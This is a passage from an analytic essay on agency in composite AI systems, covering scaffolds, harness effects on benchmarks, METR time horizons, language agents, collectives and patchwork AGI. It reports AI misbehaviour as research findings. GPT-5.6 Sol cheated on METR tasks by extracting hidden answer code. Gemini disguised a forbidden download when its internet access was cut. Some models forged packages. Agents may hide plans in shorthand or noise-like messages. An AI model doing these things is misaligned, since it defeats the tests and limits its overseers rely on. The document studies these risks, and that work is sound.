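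Replacing a part such as the translation model reveals less, because both arrangements will go on producing summaries with a newer one. Replacing the orchestrator is more informative. If the firm keeps the instruction in a settings file, the new orchestrator will take up the same work. But if the old one had adopted a further aim during a long run and kept it only in its working memory, that aim would disappear with it.

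The automated chief executive gives mixed results. The objective of raising earnings within the limits of the legal check predicts its choices well, and that objective stays the same if the company installs a more accurate earnings predictor. But no component in Carlsmith's description checks for faults. If the earnings predictor broke and gave every plan the same score, the connecting software would keep sending out whichever plan was listed first. A system can therefore plan in his sense and still be easy to disable, because its objective depends on a single component. Adding a component that monitors and repairs the others would make the product more reliable, but also harder to disable.

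### Ngo's collectives

No part of the automated chief executive could run a company alone. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considered the opposite case, in which every part is already a capable agent. He used the term "collective AGI" for many AI systems that work together much as people do. He thought developers might create one by training many agents together in a shared environment, or by training a single general system, copying it many times to get more work done, and letting the copies share what they learn.

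Ngo compared a group of AI systems to humanity as seen by chimpanzees. No individual human was clever enough to take over the world, but millions of people passed on knowledge and built on it until humans together were far more capable than any one of them. He therefore thought that researchers should examine the combined abilities of a group of AI systems as well as the intelligence of each one.

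*AGIs as collectives* distinguishes such a group from Drexler's CAIS. Drexler's services learn different tasks, while the members of a collective are fairly similar and may start out identical. Each member is generally intelligent, so it can change roles as the work requires. Members may also have very large-scale goals of their own, whereas Drexler wanted services with bounded tasks. Ngo also distinguishes a collective from a single AGI with many internal modules, because developers train those modules together on one objective. In a collective, training acts on the individual members, and they cooperate because they have incentives to do so.

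An orchestrated team of current language models can share features of both Ngo's collective and Drexler's CAIS, which Ngo treats as distinct. The team may consist of copies of one general model, as in Ngo's collective, but each copy has an assigned role and a limited task, as in Drexler's services. A developer can make the team more like either one by changing its instructions and permissions.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's essay, doubted that there was a sharp boundary between one AI and several. He suggested that if someone cut every cable between two sets of computers and both sides still showed optimising behaviour, it would make sense to speak of more than one AI. Two halves of Ngo's collective could both carry on after such a cut, but the automated chief executive would not divide this way. Cutting off the earnings predictor from everything else would leave one side with forecasts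 but nothing to choose, and the other with plans but no ranking of them.

People can remove a bad objective from the automated chief executive by changing the ranking. But if each member of a collective has the objective, cutting the links between members reduces what they can achieve together and leaves every member pursuing it.

Ngo did not conclude that collectives are more dangerous than single systems of equal ability. The members of a collective need a common language to exchange information, and people might be able to read it, especially if people limit how much the members can send. Hobson replied that a tight limit could also push the members to compress their messages until they looked like random noise. Ngo also pointed out that a collective can redesign its rules for working together, much as people can improve their institutions more easily than their brains.

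Retraining a collective to correct its goals could be harder than retraining a single member, even for developers who know how to do the latter. If a whole team receives one reward for a joint task, it is difficult to work out which member earned it. An agent that starts to learn a new skill may also get in the others' way, which lowers the team's reward and teaches the agent to stop trying.

Ngo leaned towards thinking that a collective would be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single system, because its members would pursue different goals. But competition among members could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, he argued, as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. He expected the danger to depend mainly on how developers train the members, and was unsure whether a collective or a single system would be preferable for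 any given training method.

When Dai asked what he meant by "safer", Ngo said that extreme agency is an important part of the main argument for AI risk, so reducing it should reduce the risk, all else being equal. Dai objected to calling a system safer merely because it is less agentic. He said there were many separate arguments for AI risk, most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe, and the few safe designs might well be agentic. Ngo replied that most of those arguments had not yet been scrutinized enough to deserve much confidence. Holding everything else equal is also hard in a composite system. The law firm could make its orchestrator less agentic by fixing the order of steps, but it would also lose the ability to notice a bad translation.

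### What follows if the whole is an agent

Carlsmith's definition of planning depends on how predictable a system's behaviour is, not on what happens inside it. His argument is therefore compatible with the view that "agent" is only a convenient description of the bakery company's software, which really consists of forecasts, a ranking and some task lists. If the software will buy the mill whenever the forecasts favour doing so, the company's competitors lose their independent supply of flour whether or not the software counts as an agent.

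The sceptic has a better case when describing a system as having a goal does not help predict what it will do. People can find a goal for almost anything after the event, and engineers can often read a composite system's code and logs, which economists cannot do with a firm. Engineers can explain everything the fixed pipeline does from its logs, so talk of goals adds nothing. The orchestrated team's logs show what happened but are of limited help in predicting how the team will respond to a new fault. Engineers still need those logs to find out which part to repair, just as the committee's chair would need to know about B's tactical vote.

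People live with powerful corporations, but that may not show that they could live with powerful group agents made up of AI systems. Carlsmith, who counts corporations as human, grants that they can do much more than individuals, especially when they can divide the work among many people. But he points out that human abilities constrain them and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human corporation. A bakery chain run by people can falsify its time sheets only if somebody agrees to do it or fails to notice. An automated chain has this limit only if its developers have built it into the components or the software that connects them.

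Carlsmith says that his emphasis on intelligent agents could mislead if groups, technology and culture explain more of human power than individual intelligence does. In that case, the history of corporations and states would be more relevant to AI, though not necessarily a reassuring precedent.

Group agents can also do great harm without aiming to. List discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The company was a group agent by List's standard, and its failure was carelessness. So even if a composite system is an agent, any damage it does may not come from its objective.

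Carlsmith's argument needs separate support for its claims about faulty objectives and about power-seeking. He calls unintended behaviour misaligned only if it comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A system that tries to make money on the stock market and misjudges a share price has made a mistake, but it is not misaligned. He admits he has no rigorous way to make this distinction, and modular systems make it harder. In the bakery company, the earnings predictor supplies both the belief about what a plan will do and the score the system tries to raise. If the predictor overrates a plan, one engineer could call this a false belief and another could say the system is pursuing the wrong target.

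The legal check has a similar weakness. It tests whether judges would probably approve a plan, so a harmful plan that people find hard to understand could pass. If the generator proposes thousands of plans, the ranking will tend to favor those that benefit from errors in both predictors, even though no component is trying to deceive anyone.

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* argues that whether a planner seeks power also depends on its goals and on how consistently it pursues them. Buying the mill gives the bakery company power over its competitors, but if its owners wanted that power, the purchase is not a sign of misalignment. The length of the forecast matters too. If the earnings predictor looked only three months ahead, the mill would appear as a large expense with little return, and an investment that pays off sooner would rank higher. Carlsmith's automated chief executive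 plans for long-term earnings, and over twenty years the company could profit from every competitor that has to buy its flour.

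## How much agency can software add to a language model from outside?

Carlsmith's automated chief executive is a thought experiment. The closest real systems are usually simpler, with one language model and a scaffold that keeps calling it. Suppose a theatre asks such a system to fix a booking page that sometimes charges customers twice. The scaffold runs a six-step loop.

| Step | What the software does | What the model has to do |
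|---|---|---|
| State the goal | Puts the same sentence at the top of every request | Understand it |
| Ask for the next action | Sends the goal, the history and a list of tools | Choose an action that helps |
| Run the action | Carries it out, if the permissions allow | Write the command correctly |
| Record the result | Adds it to the history, and shortens the history when it grows too long | Often, write the summary |
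| Check progress | Runs a test or asks for a review | Recognise a mistake and find a way round it |
| Repeat | Calls the model again until the test passes or the money runs out | Nothing |

The model might first request the payment code. The software opens the file and adds it to the history, and on the next call the model may detect that a second click sends a second payment. It proposes a change, and the software applies it and runs a trial purchase. The loop ends if the trial customer pays only once.

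As in the purchasing office, the software supplies the persistent objective, and situational knowledge comes partly from the model's training and partly from the history. Strategic awareness can arise the same way if the model has learned what an administrator's password can be used for and the history shows where the theatre keeps it.

Planning depends mostly on the model. If the scaffold called a program that picked actions at random, the loop would keep running without making progress on repairing the page. A capable model without the loop would make one suggestion and stop.

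Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe the loop as a control system. At each step, the scaffold holds a state containing the history and any stored notes. It shows the model part of that state, and the model returns an action. A tool carries out the action and returns an observation, and the scaffold builds the next state from the old state, the action and the observation. Because the model has no other memory between steps, Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovering from errors and staying coherent over a long task are properties of the scaffold. This conclusion seems too strong for systems in which the model writes the notes that the scaffold passes on.

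### The first language agents

The standard simple version of the loop is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in October 2022. The model writes a brief thought about what to do and then an action, such as a search. The software adds the result and prompts the model for the next thought.

Two free programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, made the idea famous in spring 2023. AutoGPT let a user type in a goal, then left GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to search the web, write files and decide its own next steps. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks and called the model repeatedly. One call carried out the task at the top of the list, another added new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list.

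Both programs attracted a lot of interest but finished few long jobs. Users complained that the programs repeated searches, added tasks faster than they completed them and drifted from the aim. The software did provide a persistent objective, by storing the aim and calling the model repeatedly. But the version of GPT-4 most users had could take in only a few thousand words at once, and it probably had little training in using tools over many steps. An early mistake could therefore stay in the history and cause errors in every later call.

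Other additions to existing models worked better. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, showing it solved examples, or generating many answers and choosing the best. They compared the techniques by their "compute-equivalent gain". If a model scores 60 per cent on a test with a technique, and would have to be trained with five times as much computing to score 60 per cent without it, the technique's gain is 5.

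Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. One agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with showing the model a few examples. But it cost about 80 times as much to run, so much of the improvement may have come from using more computing per problem. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They also found that many techniques only began to work once models were large enough, which may partly explain why AutoGPT and BabyAGI struggled.

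### One model in several scaffolds

The largest recent difference between harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, which scores players partly on how few actions they need. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

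| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run with the Standard harness.

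The adapter's advantage is that it keeps the model's own plans and discoveries available for the next move. Neither harness has a planning step. Extra reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter, which suggests that much of the effort in the Standard harness went into re-deriving what the model had already worked out.

OpenAI had reported the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it also says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official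 harness put the model in a situation unlike its training.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7 per cent, so changing the harness added the other 37 points.

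Zhang and colleagues collected more cases. On a test of software repair called SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the problems with a standardised scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Six leading models tested with the standardised scaffold scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another. They argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable models. This claim depends heavily on the word "comparable", since almost any other factor will look important if the models are nearly equal.

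A scaffold with less software can work better. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the company Vercel cut an agent's tools from fifteen to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested planning more directly. Starace ran five models on GAIA, a set of research questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. The experiment compared three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one that first asked for a written plan and then carried it out, and one that gave the model separate turns as planner, actor and rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds and was lowest with ReAct, while GPT-5.5's varied by 6. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

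There are reasons to be careful with the 28 points. The figure leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. The ReAct loop also used a different web tool from the other two. Most importantly, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. This removed much of the deliberation that current products rely on, and the scaffolds that prompted the models to plan may have restored some of it.

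In other comparisons, the choice of scaffold hardly affects success. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is often asked whether its plain scaffolds understate what commercial products can do. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), with Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamples, about what chance would give. OpenAI's Codex did better than Triframe, a METR scaffold that compares several possible actions before each step, in only 14.5 per cent. METR warns that people normally use the commercial scaffolds interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

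*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, in three scaffolds on 642 software repairs. Success rates varied across scaffolds by less than 2 points for two of the models and by 7.5 for the third, Inkling. The scaffold mainly changed how many tokens, the small units of text that models process, each model used. One model used twice as many per repair in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found a wider range, up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task, with success rates that differed by no more than 8 points.

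Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation between success and failure each factor explained. The model explained 2.7 per cent, the scaffold 0.3 per cent and the choice of task 32 per cent, while most of the rest was variation from run to run. Zhang and colleagues had said that such a result would count against their thesis. It does not clearly refute the thesis, because these models solved most of the repairs in every scaffold, which left little room for differences, and Inkling was clearly weaker than the other two.

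The kind of task seems to explain some of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of models agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a test of reproducing published research and 0.15 on a test of using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain. On customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, but there were only fifteen tasks, so this is a difference of four.

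These results suggest that a scaffold can easily limit what a model can do, for example by discarding its reasoning or giving it confusing tools. Once such problems are fixed, further improvements to the scaffold often save money without adding much ability. Starace's experiment is the main exception, and it tested models without their usual reasoning.

### Planning that moved into the model

Some developers conclude that elaborate scaffolds were a temporary substitute for abilities that models now have. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and adjust it to make successful behaviour more likely. If the tasks take many steps, the model can learn to divide up a problem, test its work and change course. Developers then no longer have to build these steps into the scaffold.

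The simplest way to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's is to hold one of them fixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports results for mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of software repair tasks. The scaffold solved 52.8 per cent of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8 per cent with the later Opus 4.5. A much richer scaffold, also using Opus 4.5, solved 77.6 per cent. The newer model thus added 24 points and the richer scaffold less than 1.

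Some of the 24 points may come from memorization, because the repairs are taken from public code and Dan and colleagues note that newer models may have seen the solutions in training. The comparison also shows that the models improved but not why, since several kinds of training could have caused the improvement.

The evidence for reinforcement learning in particular is more indirect. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* observes that the length of task models can complete began to grow faster in 2024, and links this to developers spending more on reinforcement learning. Progress is also uneven, as one would expect if reinforcement learning were driving it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, says that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a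 program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. A scaffold also has less to check against in such work, so weak results there could be due to the limits of either the training or the scaffold.

In some cases the model now writes part of its own scaffold. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could run code, and the model wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. These programs then did some of the planning outside the model.

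Training can also fit a model to a particular kind of loop. METR notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, and OpenAI's account of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that its models work best in software that handles memory as their training did. A developer could therefore improve an agent by changing either the model or the software to match the other, and crediting the gain to only one of them would be arbitrary.

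### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of this progress is the 50 per cent time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model would complete half the time. METR pays people to do each task, runs the AI system six times on each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people took. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

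This measures the difficulty of tasks. It does not mean that GPT-5 can work alone for that long, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. METR also doesn't count a set of separate short jobs as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. Its longer tasks resemble debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault. This makes the measure relevant to Carlsmith's later condition that a dangerous system must be able to stick to a plan.

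The original tasks have since become too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

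*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. According to its full title, these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

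Statisticians and bloggers have questioned how precisely the time horizons can be read. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the horizons' growth rate by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make a horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

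Real work appears to be harder than the test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do unaided. METR itself cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that both the AI and its human testers attempt them without background knowledge. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's time horizon as the length of an ordinary work assignment, but success rates at OpenAI still at least roughly doubled within seven months.

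### Success over a hundred steps

Long tasks are hard partly because each step adds another chance of failure. If a system gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

Adding a checker can greatly raise the success rate on a long task. Suppose each attempt at a step is right 98 per cent of the time, the checker catches 90 per cent of wrong attempts, and the software repeats a step until the checker no longer flags it. An attempt is then wrong and caught 1.8 per cent of the time, and wrong and missed 0.2 per cent of the time. A finished step is right with probability 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.002), or about 99.8 per cent, which gives a success rate of about 82 per cent over 100 steps.

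The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and the checker is equally likely to catch any error. It also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that retries do no harm. If the checker wrongly rejects an edit to a draft, the retry would mostly waste time, but repeating a payment could do damage.

Errors are not independent in practice. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only where the results are mixed. A checker that uses the same model may also miss the same errors. If it catches 90 per cent of half the errors and none of the rest, success over 100 steps falls from 82 per cent to about 33.

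There is still some evidence that checking helps. Dan and colleagues found that, with scaffold and run length held constant, testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of a successful repair for all three models. This may be because a model is more likely to test when it is already close to a solution. Starace's more structured scaffolds also recovered from mistakes more often than ReAct on the harder questions.

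Without a checker, a model that made errors on 0.2 per cent of steps would also complete 100 steps about 82 per cent of the time. Testers therefore cannot tell from the overall success rate whether the reliability came from the model or the scaffold. To find out, they would have to remove the checker and run the system again.

### Goals written in plain language

In the loop, the goal is a sentence that people can read and change. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a 2023 paper by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argues that this makes such systems much easier to align with what people want. By "language agent" they mean a system that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as text. People can predict what it will do much as they predict each other, by asking what somebody with those beliefs and goals would do. For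 them, as for Carlsmith, it is enough that the system behaves in this way.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that language agents help with three problems. The first is reward misspecification, in which developers train a system on a score that fails to capture what they want. Developers can instead give a language agent its goal in a sentence, and the model's grasp of ordinary meaning fills in much of what the sentence leaves out. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, a program rewarded for reaching a coin may learn to run to the right if the coin is always there during training. A language agent's goal is already written down, so training does not have to instil it. The third problem is that people cannot read a network's aims from its internal numbers. Language agents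 help here because people can read their plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these advantages should cut a reasonable estimate of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, if general AI is developed, by about a factor of ten.

A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay worried that such agents might be too slow to compete with other designs. The commenter also noted that the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had worked on a related scheme, had put a lot of effort into protecting the underlying model from attack and had proposed costly solutions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did not discuss this problem.

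The growing use of reinforcement learning makes it harder to direct a model with a written goal, because the model may also have learned habits that earned rewards, and editing the goal does not remove them. A misspecified reward can therefore still affect what the model does. Sol's cheating in METR's tests may be an example, since it used methods that the tasks ruled out. Dan and colleagues saw something similar when they cut off agents' internet access. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a forbidden download request as permitted traffic, and several models forged software packages they could not obtain. These incidents show that an agent can depart from a plain instruction, though not that the models had a lasting goal of their own. Written instructions still have some influence, and METR believes that the wording of a scaffold's prompts can affect how often models cheat.

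Plans are also becoming harder to read. Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserves reasoning ARC Prize cannot see, and some of the notes it left visible were in a shorthand it had invented. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that the model has a 50 per cent time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without writing out any reasoning. A plan that takes a person half an hour to work out might therefore leave no trace in the text. Longer projects should still leave some trace, because the scaffold has to carry information from one call to the next.

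Another critic, Yum, accepted in 2024 that language agents might be easier to align but argued that this makes them more useful to people who want to cause harm. An agent that faithfully follows its goal will also follow a goal written by a criminal. Kirk-Giannini shared many of these concerns but replied that the original claim was about catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system.

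## Do several AI systems together do what none can do alone?

A scaffold lets one model keep notes and check its work, but the result still depends heavily on what that model can do. A model that lacks a skill can also be connected to a system that has it. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AI might first become general in this way, an idea they call the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. By AGI they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that a network of agents with complementary skills could reach that level before any single agent does, in which case AGI would be a "state of affairs" rather than a single machine.

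The hypothesis draws on Drexler's services and on List and Pettit's group agents, but it concerns a different danger. Tomašev and colleagues point out that developers who deliberately build a general system out of modules can add safeguards as they build. They worry more about a network of separately built agents that becomes general without anyone planning it, and perhaps without anyone noticing at first.

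Their example is a financial report that none of four AI agents could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A writes the summary.

The agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. A developer could give one agent search, document reading and code, and that agent might then produce the whole report. The example shows that a network can do something its members cannot, but the members' limits come partly from how someone divided the tools among them.

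Agents from different developers can work together in this way only if they can exchange requests and results. The Model Context Protocol, introduced by Anthropic, is a standard way for AI systems to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol is a standard way for agents to pass tasks to each other. Connecting every pair among 20 agents would take 190 separate pieces of software without a shared standard, whereas with one, each agent needs to support only that standard. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents' own skills. They expect the network of agents to stay sparse if connecting them remains expensive, but if the cost falls almost to zero, the network could become complex faster than people can build safety measures for it.

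They also think the change could be sudden. A network might already contain every skill a task needs but assign parts of the task to the wrong agents. A better orchestrator could then let the network do the task, even if no individual agent had improved. The network might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could look up each other's skills or buy them in a market. It could also include people hired for narrow jobs, as long as the agents set the objectives.

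### Composite capability

A group has a composite capability if it performs at a level that none of its members reaches alone. Suppose a task requires a score of at least 8 out of 10 on each of planning, knowledge and access (the accounts and permissions needed to act). Three agents have the following invented scores.

| | Planning | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 9 | 3 |
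| Agent C | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Best agent for each part | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The same, if handing over work costs 10% | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| The same, if handing over work costs 15% | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 |

Each agent fails two of the three requirements. If A plans, B supplies the knowledge and C acts, the group scores 9 on all three before any losses. But B may misread A's request, or C may receive a plan without the reasons behind it. The group can lose at most 1 − 8/9, or about 11 per cent, of its score and still pass, so it passes with losses of 10 per cent but fails with losses of 15 per cent.

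A new orchestrator that cut the loss from 15 to 10 per cent would raise each score by less than half a point, but the group would go from failing to passing. Tomašev and colleagues describe this kind of sudden change. It is sudden only because the task has a fixed pass mark. Across many tasks with different pass marks, the same improvement would look gradual, because the group would pass a few more tasks.

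The group's score also depends on the number of handovers. If work loses 10 per cent each time it changes hands, two handovers reduce a score of 9 to about 7.3. The group also has to let the most able agent do each part. If all three discussed every part and settled on the average of their abilities, they would score 5 on planning, 5.3 on knowledge and 4.7 on access, far worse than the best member on each.

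Separate tests of A, B and C would miss what the group can do, and experiments have found the same gap in tests for harm. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people could misuse several models of that time together even when each was safe on its own. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that agent skills, which are packaged procedures an agent can load, may look harmless individually but cause harm when an agent uses them together.

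### A team with a larger budget

Much of the enthusiasm for teams of agents comes from results like those in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes a product for researching questions. A lead agent plans the research and creates other agents to search different parts of the question in parallel. Each one returns a summary of its findings, and the lead agent combines these summaries or orders more research.

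On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team of Claude Opus 4 leading copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team divided the companies among its members and found the answers, while Opus 4 alone ran its searches one after another and failed.

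The comparison did not give the single agent and the team equal computing. Anthropic reports that an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. It is therefore unclear whether one agent could have done as well with the same number of tokens, although a single agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

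The engineers had to work to make handovers between agents efficient. Early versions of the system created 50 agents for simple questions, or had agents distract each other with constant updates. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. More detailed instructions reduced the duplication. In 2025, Anthropic still considered teams of agents a poor fit for most programming, because programming tasks have fewer parts that agents can do separately and each part depends on the others.

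### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, giving single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, leaving out a few because one model was withdrawn.

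The teams used four designs. In the independent design, agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In the decentralised design, agents debated with each other. The hybrid design had an orchestrator, and the other agents could also message each other.

| Task | Success of one agent | Success of the best team | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
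|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

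A team did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent on average across all tasks and team designs, but the individual results included very large gains and losses.

The clearest gain came in financial analysis, which resembles the example of the patchwork hypothesis. In the centralised team, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent searched in sequence and covered less. With equal budgets and a pass mark of half the tasks, the team would pass and the single agent would fail, so this is a composite capability. The team's members were copies of one model with the same tools, so the gain came from dividing the work and did not require complementary skills.

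The Minecraft tasks gave the opposite result. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. In the centralised team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the available materials and a third crafted the wall. Looking up the recipe took only one step and every agent could already see the materials, so giving those two jobs to separate agents only added messages. In such tasks each step changes what the next one has to do, and agents that share a fixed budget use part of it to tell each other what has changed.

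The differences on software repair and command-line work are less reliable. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each set, so the result for one model with one design is typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. A capable agent leaves a team little to improve, but the team still has the overhead of coordinating. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two sets of tasks covering software repair and command-line work. It is a tendency at best, because on office work a single agent succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time and the decentralised team still did slightly better. The statistical effect behind the threshold also stops being significant once the analysis allows for the results coming from only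 six sets of tasks.

The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised ones. This factor estimates how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how much more often teams failed. Teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. An orchestrator that checks the work does seem to help, since independent teams had the lowest overall success rate.

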